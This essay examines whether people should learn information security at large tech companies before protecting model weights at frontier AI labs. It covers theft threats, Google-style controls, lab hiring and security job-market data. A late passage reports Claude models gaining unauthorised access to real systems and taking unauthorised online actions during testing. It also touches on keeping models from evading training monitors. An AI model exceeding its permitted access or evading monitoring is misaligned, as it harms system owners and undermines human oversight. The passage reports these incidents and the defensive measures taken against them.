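# Training in information security at a large technology company before working at a frontier AI lab

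## What AI labs need to protect, and where the advice comes from

Information security is the work of preventing unauthorised people or programs from reading, changing or disrupting data and computer systems. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), need a great deal of it because their main product is a set of files that a thief could copy. People who want to help protect those files are often advised to learn security at a large technology company before moving to a lab.

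The advice to work in big tech first is a summary of several views. Readers tend to credit it to two Anthropic employees, Nova DasSarma and Jason Clinton, and to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, but none of the three put it quite that way. DasSarma compared Google with startups, Clinton would try a mission-driven startup first if he were 22, and 80,000 Hours now tells experienced people to apply to labs right away. Of the two practitioners, only Clinton took the big tech path himself.

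### Model weights

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. DasSarma told Rob Wiblin in a March 2022 interview for 80,000 Hours that the weights are attractive to thieves because a couple of gigabytes of data might have cost millions of dollars to produce.

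Training costs soon grew beyond that. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez and Keiran Harris in 2024, Nevo, director of the Meselson Center at the research institute RAND, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding staff and infrastructure. Running a finished language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Someone who stole the weights would still need some hardware, some knowledge of machine learning and perhaps design details that aren't in the weights, but Nevo thought these were minor compared with the cost of producing the weights.

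Theft also removes most of a lab's safeguards. A lab that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor what customers ask for, but it can't see what a thief does with a copy on private machines. Labs also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and Nevo pointed out that a thief can undo the training with further training, known as fine-tuning.

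Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would lose its value once the next generation came out. Nevo said the model's age matters for economic competition between countries, though even an old model might save the thief years. He said age matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the lab has built a better one.

DasSarma doubted that the files stolen from the chip designer Nvidia in February 2022 would help a rival much, because turning chip designs into chips takes factories and very skilled engineers, and Nvidia would have moved on by the time anyone managed it. A lab whose model weights are stolen has far less of that protection, because the weights are already the finished product.

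Anyone with enough accounts can try to copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it doesn't transfer the model's weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. Stopping distillation mostly means spotting suspicious customers, whereas protecting weights means controlling who and what can reach the files.

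A lab's security staff protect more than weights. DasSarma also mentioned code, and research that could be used for harmful as well as useful ends. She considered it a security problem if a model reveals passwords or social security numbers, or writes code that then runs with network access. She thought the industry's usual methods for isolating such code were poor. In effect, the lab has to treat its own model as a program that might do something unauthorised.

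### Who might steal them

DasSarma sorted attackers into individuals, cybercriminals and states. The individuals include people inside the organisation, who pose an insider threat, meaning harm from someone or something with legitimate access. Criminals mostly want money, and can sell what they steal or use ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. States have intelligence services and may want the technology for themselves. She added that in some countries there is little separation between these groups.

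Her remedies for insider threats were fairly ordinary: keeping the organisation small, checking people's backgrounds, limiting who can touch the weights and watching for odd behaviour. For example, if every employee works in San Francisco and someone opens a file from Omaha, an alarm should go off. Nevo used a calculation to show why limiting access matters so much. If a lab's chief executive gave access to 50 employees and was 98 percent sure of each one, the chance that all 50 were trustworthy would be 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. That leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98 percent is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person is an independent risk. But the exact figure doesn't much affect the conclusion that the chance of everyone being trustworthy falls quickly as more people get access.

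States are the hardest attackers to stop. Security specialists use the term "advanced persistent threat" for a skilled, well-funded attacker, often a state, that works against one target for months or years. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and was attributed by investigators to a Russian espionage group. The attackers got into the system that SolarWinds, a software company, used to send updates to its customers. About 18,000 organisations installed updates containing a backdoor. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and directed each intrusion by hand. They went undetected for around 14 months.

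A state can also use simpler methods. DasSarma thought the most effective attack would always be a social one, in which someone befriends an employee, gets let into the building and plugs in a USB stick. The employee doesn't have to be important, and could be someone in operations whose laptop connects to the company's wifi.

The labs do not yet have adequate defences against the best-resourced attackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report of 4 December that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for attacks by states. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the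 method, but Anthropic had already conceded much of the substance in August, when it said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using new chains of software flaws.

### Where the advice comes from

The advice is based on the idea of career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that improve a person's later options. A first job that does little good in itself can be worth taking for the career capital alone, as long as the person later uses that capital to do good.

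Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser made an early version of the argument in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Both worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, though they were not stating its official position. They expected states and others to mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects. They feared that a reckless or malicious group might steal very powerful AI and be the first to deploy it, and that the threat of theft might worsen a race between developers, leaving less time to make the systems safe.

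Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and more than a year later had not found one. Good candidates could choose among jobs with large teams, interesting problems and six- to seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's role was unusual and would bring less prestige and career capital than a job at a large technology company. Zabel and Muehlhauser concluded that people who already cared about catastrophic risk might fill the gap if they first acquired the skills. They estimated current demand at roughly 3 to 15 people, mostly for AI-related work, and thought it would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years. They considered demand for more than 75 at least plausible.

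Their "current best guess" about where to learn was a top team in industry, such as the security staff at Google or another major technology company, or perhaps a government agency such as the NSA in the United States or GCHQ in Britain. This is about as close as any early source comes to "big tech first". The people they had consulted disagreed about it, and they themselves had not looked closely into how best to enter the field. They suggested the switch only to people who could live with not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. They also did not explain in any detail why a large company would teach security better than a small one. At least one reader commented that the post had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation at Google as a security engineer.

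The government half of their guess has held up well. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic's filing before its stock market listing gives one reason for such hires, which is that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs.

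Jarrah Bloomfield made the fuller case for training first in a 2023 career profile for 80,000 Hours. Bloomfield advised spending the first few years in whichever job would build knowledge and ability fastest. That often rules out the organisations a reader most wants to help, because many of them are small, with one security specialist or none, and have nobody to teach a beginner across the range of technical areas the work involves.

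On this view, a good first employer already does security reasonably well. Newcomers see what good security looks like and what stops even a competent organisation from doing everything it should. Experienced colleagues can tell them what is feasible, which is quicker than running into every obstacle alone. Bloomfield thought that technology and financial companies had the stronger reputations for security. Specialist security firms were also good places to learn, whether they did consulting, ran other companies' security or sold security software. Government cybersecurity agencies offered experience that is hard to get elsewhere.

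Bloomfield also preferred defensive roles, such as security analyst or security engineer, to offensive ones, because they cover most of what an organisation has to protect and show how hard it is to put security measures in place. Offensive roles, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, teach useful things but give a narrower view. They exist mainly at very large organisations and at firms that sell the service, whose staff have little say over which clients they help.

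Once skilled, the person was supposed to leave for important work at a government agency, nonprofit or company. The profile's examples included AI research labs and organisations that handle dangerous biological information. The argument relies mostly on this second step, because Bloomfield held that the good a security specialist does depends largely on what the employer does.

Bloomfield also warned about a kind of job that teaches less than it seems to. Many organisations have a security team mainly to meet regulations and the standards their customers expect. When they apply those standards without concern for results, they produce "security theatre", and the people doing the work often realise that they are barely making the organisation safer. This partly conflicts with the recommendation to work at financial companies. DasSarma, who had dealt with a number of banks in her previous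 job, found that many people there cared more about profit than about security beyond compliance. Banks and their teams vary, but her experience suggests that an industry's reputation is a weak guide to what a beginner will learn in a particular job.

Soon afterwards 80,000 Hours, in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, ranked the field among the highest-impact careers it had researched. It argued partly that the downside is small, because someone who never finds a job at an important organisation still has skills that employers want. Zabel and Muehlhauser had made much the same point four years earlier. This argument supports learning security in general but does not settle where to learn it.

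### DasSarma and Clinton

DasSarma studied information systems at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and worked as a system administrator for university research groups and then as a data engineer at various technology companies. She did not come up through a large company's security team. By the time of the 2022 interview, she was Anthropic's lead systems architect, responsible for its security and for getting as much useful computation as possible out of its machines. She had also co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit that was building a computing cluster for academic safety researchers. A Google Cloud speaker biography now lists her as Systems Lead at Anthropic and a member of its technical staff, working on large-scale infrastructure and operational security.

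Clinton's career fits the advice much better. According to his speaker biography from the data and AI company Databricks, he spent more than a decade at Google, where he worked on ChromeOS and Android Pay and eventually led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser. His job there was to defend against advanced persistent threats, the class of attacker that most worries the labs. He joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer (CISO).

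Hill reported in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Vitaly Gudanets had become Anthropic's CISO after nearly four years in the same role at Netflix, and The Stack also reported that Clinton was staying on as deputy CISO. Gudanets had also spent over a decade at Google, where his last role was vice president of security engineering. Both of Anthropic's CISOs therefore learned much of their trade at Google, but they joined Anthropic as senior people, so their position was quite different from that of a graduate choosing a first job.

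## What security work at a large company teaches, and what carries over

Part of Clinton's job at Google was training software engineers to be security engineers. By early 2023 he had led the Chrome Infrastructure Security team for three years. Some members joined with security skills, and he put the others, who were strong general engineers interested in security, through an 18-month training programme. The first five months covered theory, using *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a free book in which Google engineers explain how the company protects its own systems. The trainees also practised what they read and shadowed colleagues during security reviews of real systems.

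Clinton said the programme had worked, though he didn't say how many people finished it or what they did afterwards. The participants were already good enough engineers for Google to employ them. His experience suggests that a working engineer can move into security in about a year and a half with good teaching, but it is a poor guide to how long a beginner would need.

In April 2023, the month he joined Anthropic, Clinton was due to start an online club on the same book for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The club would meet for an hour every two weeks, 11 times in all, and discuss two chapters each time. He expected each pair of chapters to take one to two hours to read, so the whole course would take 22 to 33 hours, including the meetings. He wanted members to have about three years' experience of engineering on real systems. When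 someone asked which parts would be too hard for a recent graduate, he said all of them. He called the club a significant first step, but not sufficient for a career change.

Anyone can read the book, but the rest of the programme is much harder to get outside a company like Google because it requires live systems to practise on and experienced reviewers to watch.

### How the practices would protect model weights

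The book is mostly about ordinary company and customer data, but its methods suit model weights quite well. Suppose an attacker tricks an engineer at an AI lab into typing her password into a fake website, then uses her login to request a copy of the weights.

The first obstacle should be least privilege, giving each person or program only the access that the current task requires. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends sorting data by sensitivity, and in its example nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive class. The engineer's login alone wouldn't open the weights. The attacker would have to request temporary access and give a reason, such as the number of an open support ticket, and software would check that the ticket was real and matched the request. The attempt might fail even earlier. Google's systems check the device as well as the user,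 and they give a machine no extra trust for being on the office network.

Barrett and colleagues also prefer commands that each do one thing over commands that give someone general control of a machine. A lab could let the engineer send prompts to a model or start a test without giving her any command that copies the model's weights. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) makes a similar point. Staff use the weights all the time, but most of that work doesn't require free access to the whole file, so a lab can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying.

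If a copying command does exist, a second employee should have to approve each use of it, a rule called multi-party authorisation. In the calculation Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris, 50 trusted employees left a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak. With this rule, a leak through the command would take two willing employees. On the same assumptions, the chance that the 50 include at least two is about 26 percent, and they would still have to find each other.

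Approval has its own weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager's request. An attacker who can break into one company laptop can probably also break into the approver's, since a large company's laptops tend to be alike. Google addresses this by asking for confirmation on a separately secured phone. In the example, the real engineer would see a prompt about a request she never made. The phone wouldn't help if she were the thief, so the lab also needs a second person's approval.

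The attacker might then stop asking for the weights and target software that already has access to them. A doctored version of the program that runs the model for customers could send the weights out. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, describes a defence against this. A second engineer reviews every change to the source code. The code is then built into a finished program on a locked-down automated system, rather than on somebody's laptop, and the system attaches a signed record of what went into it. The servers run only programs that have an acceptable record.

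Changes to settings also need review. An attacker who can edit the list of people allowed to read a storage folder doesn't have to touch the software, so Spradlin and colleagues would require review for changes to that list. They acknowledge that these controls can still fail if insiders collude or an attacker takes over several accounts.

Google uses this method widely. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* covers its use on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs across its data centres. Google's *The Chromium Chronicle #23* describes verified builds in the Chrome infrastructure, the area that Clinton's team protected. The aim there was to prevent any one person from tampering with a build undetected.

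Even if every request fails, the lab needs to notice that someone is trying. Useful logs record specific actions, because an entry showing only that an engineer opened a session reveals little about what she did. At Google, teammates review each other's use of emergency access, since they know what the work normally looks like. A central team looks for intruders across departments, since an intruder may do only one odd thing in each.

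Model weights are easier to watch than most secrets because the files are so large. RAND assumed that a frontier model takes up terabytes. Copying two terabytes through a connection limited to 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, which would give the security team a decent chance of stopping it. Without a limit on outgoing traffic, the team might have only minutes.

Google lists locking a compromised account, such as the engineer's, before the investigation is complete as a common mistake, because it alerts the attacker. The attacker may then go quiet and keep another way in, or do as much damage as possible before leaving. Google makes an exception for imminent and clearly identifiable risks. In *Recovery and Aftermath*, Perry, O'Connor and colleagues also accept that a team may have to act early if the attacker is already taking sensitive data. A half-finished copy of the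 weights surely qualifies. If the attacker's request was refused, the decision is harder, and the team might watch for a while to find out how the attacker got the login and whether there are others.

To clean up afterwards, the lab would replace passwords and keys, starting with administrators' accounts, and reinstall any compromised machine from a clean copy. The signed build records would help it find every program built while the attacker was inside. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, points out that going back to an older version can be risky because it may contain a security flaw that the newer one fixed. Finally, the team would write a review of what went wrong and assign each repair to someone.

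A company can restore a wrecked database from a backup, but it can't make model weights secret again once someone else has a copy. An engineer who comes from a service where quick recovery was the main concern would have to focus much more on preventing anyone from copying the weights.

### What labs ask for

Anthropic's job adverts list many of the same skills. The *Senior Software Security Engineer* advert lists 5 to 15 or more years of experience building and maintaining critical systems at scale. The work includes access controls, secure build systems and Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many machines. The *Systems Integrity Security Architect* role is more specialised, and its advert lists at least eight years in systems security, including five on hardware and firmware (the low-level software built into a machine's components). The architect will design ways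 for a machine to check its software at startup and prove to other machines what it is running, and will set policies for multi-party authorisation.

A guide for applicants to Anthropic's security teams describes work much like Google's. It mentions signed build records and servers that accept only authorised programs, and it bases the work on SLSA, a public framework for securing how software is built. The interviews include coding, system design and a presentation of a technical project, so someone who has only written policies or filled in compliance forms would probably struggle.

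In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) advertised a more experimental role. Its Security Labs projects last about six months and test ideas that may fail, such as whether researchers could work in extreme isolation or without touching the raw weights. Applicants need at least seven years in software or security engineering. Experience with machine learning infrastructure is an advantage but not a requirement, as with the hardware role.

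None of the three adverts requires a background in big tech. They list years of experience and, for the software role, work on large systems, but people can get both at other kinds of employer. The years are still an obstacle for beginners. An engineer with the three years' experience that Clinton wanted for his book club, followed by his 18-month programme, would have four and a half years, slightly less than the lowest figure in these adverts. However, Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement.

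DasSarma sounded less strict in 2022, when she told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's security work could suit people from very broad backgrounds. She thought it was pretty important to have worked with a large system, but most important to have a creative security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could break or bypass a system. She compared bad security to a tall fence post in a desert, which an attacker can walk around, and said a good security engineer tries to build an actual fence.

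### How far ordinary good practice goes

RAND's 2024 report gives a rough idea of how much these skills will help secure a lab. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, and they thank Clinton in the acknowledgements. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers.

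*Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the rest of the scale. A lab at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 protects against both criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 is meant to protect against a state that has made the lab a priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, which is close to the outside assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026.

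RAND has since extended the scheme to research know-how, meaning the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five matching levels for protecting it. The two lowest levels are close to the industry's existing best practice. Level 3 adds measures such as formal data classification and an insider-threat programme, and still seems manageable for an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 may involve shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of the measures may be impossible without a government's help.

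This suggests that experience at a well-run technology company is most useful up to about level 3. Above that, a background in intelligence or other classified work may be more useful. The boundary is less certain for model weights, which are easier to secure than know-how.

Labs still have plenty of ordinary security work to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in early April, after the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anyone who had read the Google book would recognise the measures. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity.

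Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Like Clinton's programme, this suggests that good general engineers can be useful in security fairly quickly, at least when specialists decide what needs doing. It doesn't show that they could have planned the work themselves.

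### What carries over poorly

DasSarma compared Google with startups when asked about formal training courses for people who wanted to get better at DevOps, the work of running the systems that software depends on. She wasn't talking about security jobs in particular. She said a newcomer would get more mentorship at a place like Google, but that Google had already solved many of the hard problems and built tools around the solutions. An engineer launching a product there has a set path to follow. At the startups where she had worked, she had to look at the problem, draw a design on paper, then build it with whatever tools she chose.

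She thought people at large companies might need their own projects to find out whether they could apply what they had learned. Cloud companies often give new users around $200 of free credit, which is enough to run something interesting for a long time. She mainly advised building a service and releasing it publicly, because real users do things the designer never expected.

Security engineers probably have the same problem. Someone at Google may use an approval system every day without ever having had to choose one or persuade impatient colleagues to accept it. Spradlin and colleagues say that their more advanced measures may require custom infrastructure and may not make sense for small organisations. Anthropic seems to want people who have worked in both large and small organisations. It asks for experience supporting fast-paced startup teams in its software security advert, and in its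 Security Labs advert it favours a background in rapid iteration over one in rigid change control.

A lab's equipment can also be less trustworthy than a newcomer expects. In 2024 Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", and worse than other software infrastructure. Independent experts usually don't audit the firmware on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. Common training software relies on a sprawling collection of third-party code, and the documentation for some of it warns against using it where security matters. Someone used to Google's tested internal tools would first have to find out which parts of the system can be trusted, and would also have to avoid slowing down training, which is extremely expensive.

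Protecting research know-how calls for less openness. Google gives its engineers broad access to source code, and Barrett and colleagues defend this partly because it helps people learn and makes bad code harder to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, want the most valuable techniques split up so that few people know everything. They report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief could memorize such a technique or pick it up from a careless conversation at a conference, and code review and signed builds would not prevent either.

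The least familiar part of the job is containing the lab's own models. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested on cybersecurity tasks with their usual safeguards deliberately removed, and an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during its own testing, in which the testers had intentionally allowed internet access.

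Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It paused some tests, added monitoring that can stop a model in real time, and moved its riskiest internal cyber tests into stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to verify their isolation before every evaluation. Google's engineers had recommended layered defences for years, so a good security engineer from a large company could have spotted this weakness without knowing much about AI.

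Other parts of the problem have no close equivalent in ordinary security work. When Anthropic added similar monitoring to some of its training, it had to design the monitor so that training wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic's staff also use AI agents that work on their own for hours and need access to internal systems. Access rules written for employees with stable jobs, or for programs that repeat one task, don't fit these agents well, and one of Anthropic's security teams is adapting its access systems to them. Large technology companies are starting to use such agents too, and Google trains frontier models, so some engineers will meet these problems without leaving big tech.

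## How scarce the people are

Whether more people should train for this work depends partly on how hard it is to hire them. "Security talent is scarce" may refer to security workers in general, senior ones, or people who combine security skill with knowledge of AI and concern about catastrophic risk. The evidence for a general shortage is weak, and beginners face a poor job market. Experienced specialists do seem hard to hire. People with all three traits are probably rare too, but most of the evidence comes from organisations that want more of them to apply.

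### Security workers in general

In *Information Security Analysts*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 192,900 information security analyst jobs in 2025 and projected 233,400 in 2035. That is a 21 percent rise, compared with 6 percent for computer occupations and 3 percent for all jobs. The bureau expects about 14,100 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave. When 80,000 Hours made information security a priority career path in 2023, it cited an older projection of 35 percent growth between 2021 and 2031.

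Fast growth doesn't prove a shortage, because the number of applicants can grow too. The *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), which contractors wrote for the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), counted about 25,000 degrees and certificates in computer security in 2022, nearly four times as many as in 2012. The researchers thought the country might not lack new workers. People they interviewed said there were few entry-level openings and that employers wanted certifications and experience in another computing job as well as a degree.

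NCSES estimated that the United States has between 164,000 and nearly 3.5 million security workers, depending on who counts as one.

The best-known shortage figure came from ISC2, a membership body that awards security certifications. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* reported ISC2's 2024 estimate that the world had about 5.5 million security workers and needed another 4.8 million. ISC2 calculated this "gap" by estimating how many people organisations needed to be properly secure, partly by asking security staff, and comparing that with the number available. *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros* (Bradbury, 2024) explained that the calculation also allowed for people entering and leaving the field, and used some data sources that ISC2 didn't disclose.

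The gap measures how many more people managers believe their teams need, even if their companies don't intend to pay for them, so it is not a count of vacancies. One security manager at a large e-commerce company told Bradbury that every assessment found too few staff, but there was no money to hire more. In 2024 the gap grew by 19 percent while the workforce grew by 0.1 percent.

Jonathan Care, an industry analyst, pointed out that a large gap suits ISC2 because it sells certificates. Ira Winkler, an early ISC2 member, accused it of promoting a false picture of a plentiful job market while people who had lost their jobs were searching for six months to more than a year. An ISC2 executive replied that other organisations already counted vacancies and that ISC2 wanted to "keep the conversation on growth". The following year, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Workforce Study* (2025) dropped its estimate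 of the gap because respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff.

Job adverts are a closer guide to what employers will pay for. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US security adverts in the first nine months of the year, down 26.4 percent from a year earlier and the lowest total for those months since its series began in 2023. An unusually strong 2025 exaggerates the fall. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, noted that the total was only about 4 percent below 2024. Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, reported that the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5 percent of each other, so demand may have settled at a lower level.

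Other counts are much higher. NICE (2025), a US government programme for cybersecurity education, reported 514,359 listings over 12 months, using data from the website CyberSeek. CyberSN, a staffing firm, found 392,356 in 2025. Adverts can also exaggerate hiring, since some companies post "ghost jobs" they don't plan to fill, to look as if they are recruiting.

Only 9.5 percent of the 2026 adverts, about 22,400 in nine months, were for entry-level jobs. The share was 24.1 percent in governance, risk and compliance, but 7.3 percent in defence, which includes the engineers and analysts who run security controls. Compliance is the easiest way in for a beginner, but it can be the kind of work that Bloomfield warned might teach little about real security.

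Large companies have also been cutting security staff. In ISC2's 2025 survey of 16,029 people, 32 percent of those at organisations with at least 10,000 staff reported security layoffs in the past year, compared with 17 percent at organisations with fewer than 100. Nearly half of the largest organisations had frozen security hiring. A big team is more likely to lose at least one person, so the layoff figures don't show that any given job at a large company is less safe. But the hiring freezes are an obstacle to anyone who plans to train at a large company first.

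### How AI is changing entry-level work

AI has so far changed security jobs more than it has eliminated them. The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) describes a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters, 16 percent of whom said AI had reduced their headcount. Among organisations whose roles had changed, 32 percent reported reductions in security analysts, more than in any other job. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) explains that these reductions include hiring freezes and merged roles as well as layoffs.

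Security analyst is one of the jobs Bloomfield recommended for learning the trade. If software takes over the routine parts of the job, companies may need fewer trainees, which would leave fewer experienced people later. James Lyne, the SANS chief executive, made this argument. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in the idea that workers need more of it, but a finding that companies are cutting beginners' jobs is unlikely to help it sell introductory courses.

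SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports a similar pattern across the G7 countries, where senior-titled security roles grew by 65 percent and junior ones by 5.9 percent. The figures come from a consortium founded by Cisco. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, the consortium also found that 28.5 percent of security adverts asked for AI skills, up from 14.2 percent a year earlier. In the United States, however, CyberSN found that 14.6 percent of adverts mentioned AI, slightly fewer than the year before. The consortium and CyberSN used different countries, dates and definitions, so it isn't clear how much a beginner needs AI skills to get hired.

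### Senior people

Employers have far more trouble finding experienced staff than entry-level staff. In the SANS survey, 27 percent said roles needing at least 15 years' experience were the hardest to fill, while 4 percent said entry-level roles were. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer. ISACA's *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* describes the same divide, with plenty of openings for people who can demonstrate their skills and much more competition among those who can't.

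Seniority doesn't guarantee a job, though. Adverts for CISOs fell by 38.9 percent in the first nine months of 2026, to 2,832, roughly their 2024 level. Eric Mann, a former CISO, told Bradbury that he had applied for about 20 jobs a week for nine months. One company advertised a CISO post at $300,000, then offered him $162,000 for what turned out to be an infrastructure job with some security added. An employer like that may complain of a shortage when it is offering too little pay.

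Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also spoke about the failed search that Zabel and Muehlhauser had described. In an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), he said he had never seen such a hiring nightmare. When he asked a security professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed and told him that everyone asked for that, and that the good people already had exciting jobs with huge salaries and hardly any work.

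Karnofsky thought the conversation was typical of the search. But it is an anecdote about one employer, a grantmaker, which had less to offer a security engineer than an AI lab does.

In 2022, DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic could easily absorb another four or five people doing the sort of work she did. Wiblin's question followed a discussion of building computing clusters, so she wasn't talking about security alone. Her estimate was for people who already knew something about the work, and she found it hard to say how many juniors Anthropic could take.

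Anthropic now pays very well for experienced security staff. Its *Engineering Manager, Cloud Security* advert lists a base salary of $405,000, plus equity, for leading a team whose duties include protecting model weights, and its *Security Labs Engineer* advert (2026) lists $405,000 to $485,000. The median US information security analyst earned $129,180 in 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $199,850. Anthropic's roles are demanding engineering jobs in expensive cities, so the comparison exaggerates how much more it pays for similar work. The salaries still suggest that it has to compete hard for these people.

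A copy of the Security Labs advert from July says that Anthropic cares less about years of experience or work at a big company than about what applicants have built. Another version asked for at least seven years of experience. Perhaps Anthropic is willing to relax its usual requirements for people with rare skills.

The number of openings is harder to estimate. The jobs website that copied the advert listed 410 vacancies at Anthropic, but that was for the whole company. In March 2025, the 80,000 Hours job board had 91 information security jobs, from junior to senior, out of 825 in total. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser had estimated demand at 3 to 15 people. The job board covers a wider range of employers and problems than they had in mind, but demand has probably grown a lot.

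### People who combine security and AI

80,000 Hours' 2026 career profile *AI security* says the field is short of people in every area, most of all in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Infrastructure security protects the machines, networks and cloud services that models run on. Verification means checking what an AI developer is training or running, for example to enforce a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. Hardware specialists might design chips that can prove their identity and location, or packaging that reveals tampering.

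A large cloud company is an obvious place to learn infrastructure security. Few ordinary employers need someone to verify an AI treaty, but people can learn the cryptography and hardware security that this work requires elsewhere.

80,000 Hours also wants the rare people who have deep security experience and understand modern machine learning systems well. It considers the security experience much harder to acquire, because people can teach themselves most of the AI concepts they need or learn them on the job. DasSarma similarly told Wiblin in 2022 that a strong software engineer could pick up machine learning fairly easily. If they are right, the combination is scarce mainly because good security engineers are scarce, and a security engineer at a large company could become qualified without starting over.

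The profile gives no figures for any of these shortages. 80,000 Hours exists partly to persuade people to take such jobs, and its earlier evidence included AI labs' own statements that the roles were hard to fill. Labs benefit when more people apply, but they also know better than anyone how their searches have gone. Their statements are some evidence of a shortage, but figures for applicants or unfilled posts would make them more convincing.

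The ordinary job market provides only indirect evidence. US adverts for AI security engineers more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026, but still numbered only about 2,400, or 1 percent of the total. Many of those employers may just want to protect a chatbot or an office assistant. Labour statistics don't record whether an engineer worries about catastrophic risk.

### Can labs just hire professionals?

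Karnofsky said the biggest objection he heard was that AI companies could simply hire the best security people, since so many already exist. A reader raised the same objection in the comments on Bloomfield's 2023 profile, suggesting that an organisation could surely hire professionals with no particular interest in its cause and explain how its needs were unusual.

Someone replied with two examples of this going wrong. In one, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to reduce the risk of an attack that would stop it from achieving its mission. The contractors wrote the kind of security policies that reassure business customers. One policy told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale, though the company didn't want security for the sake of sales. The company had explained its motives clearly, but the person who replied thought the contractors found them hard to believe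 because many companies claim to care about more than money.

The other example was a conversation with the CISO of a large technology company about the harm a stolen AI model could do to the world. The CISO suggested that AI labs buy cyber insurance. The other person objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a language model to brainwash its citizens. The CISO first replied that nobody could sue the lab over that, but then agreed.

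These are two anecdotes from one person, and neither shows that professionals can't learn. The contractors were outsiders on a short job, whereas a lab's own staff have years to learn its priorities. The CISO example is more troubling for the big tech route, because the CISO had succeeded at the kind of company where beginners are supposed to train. Experience there may teach people to think of a breach mainly as a loss to the company.

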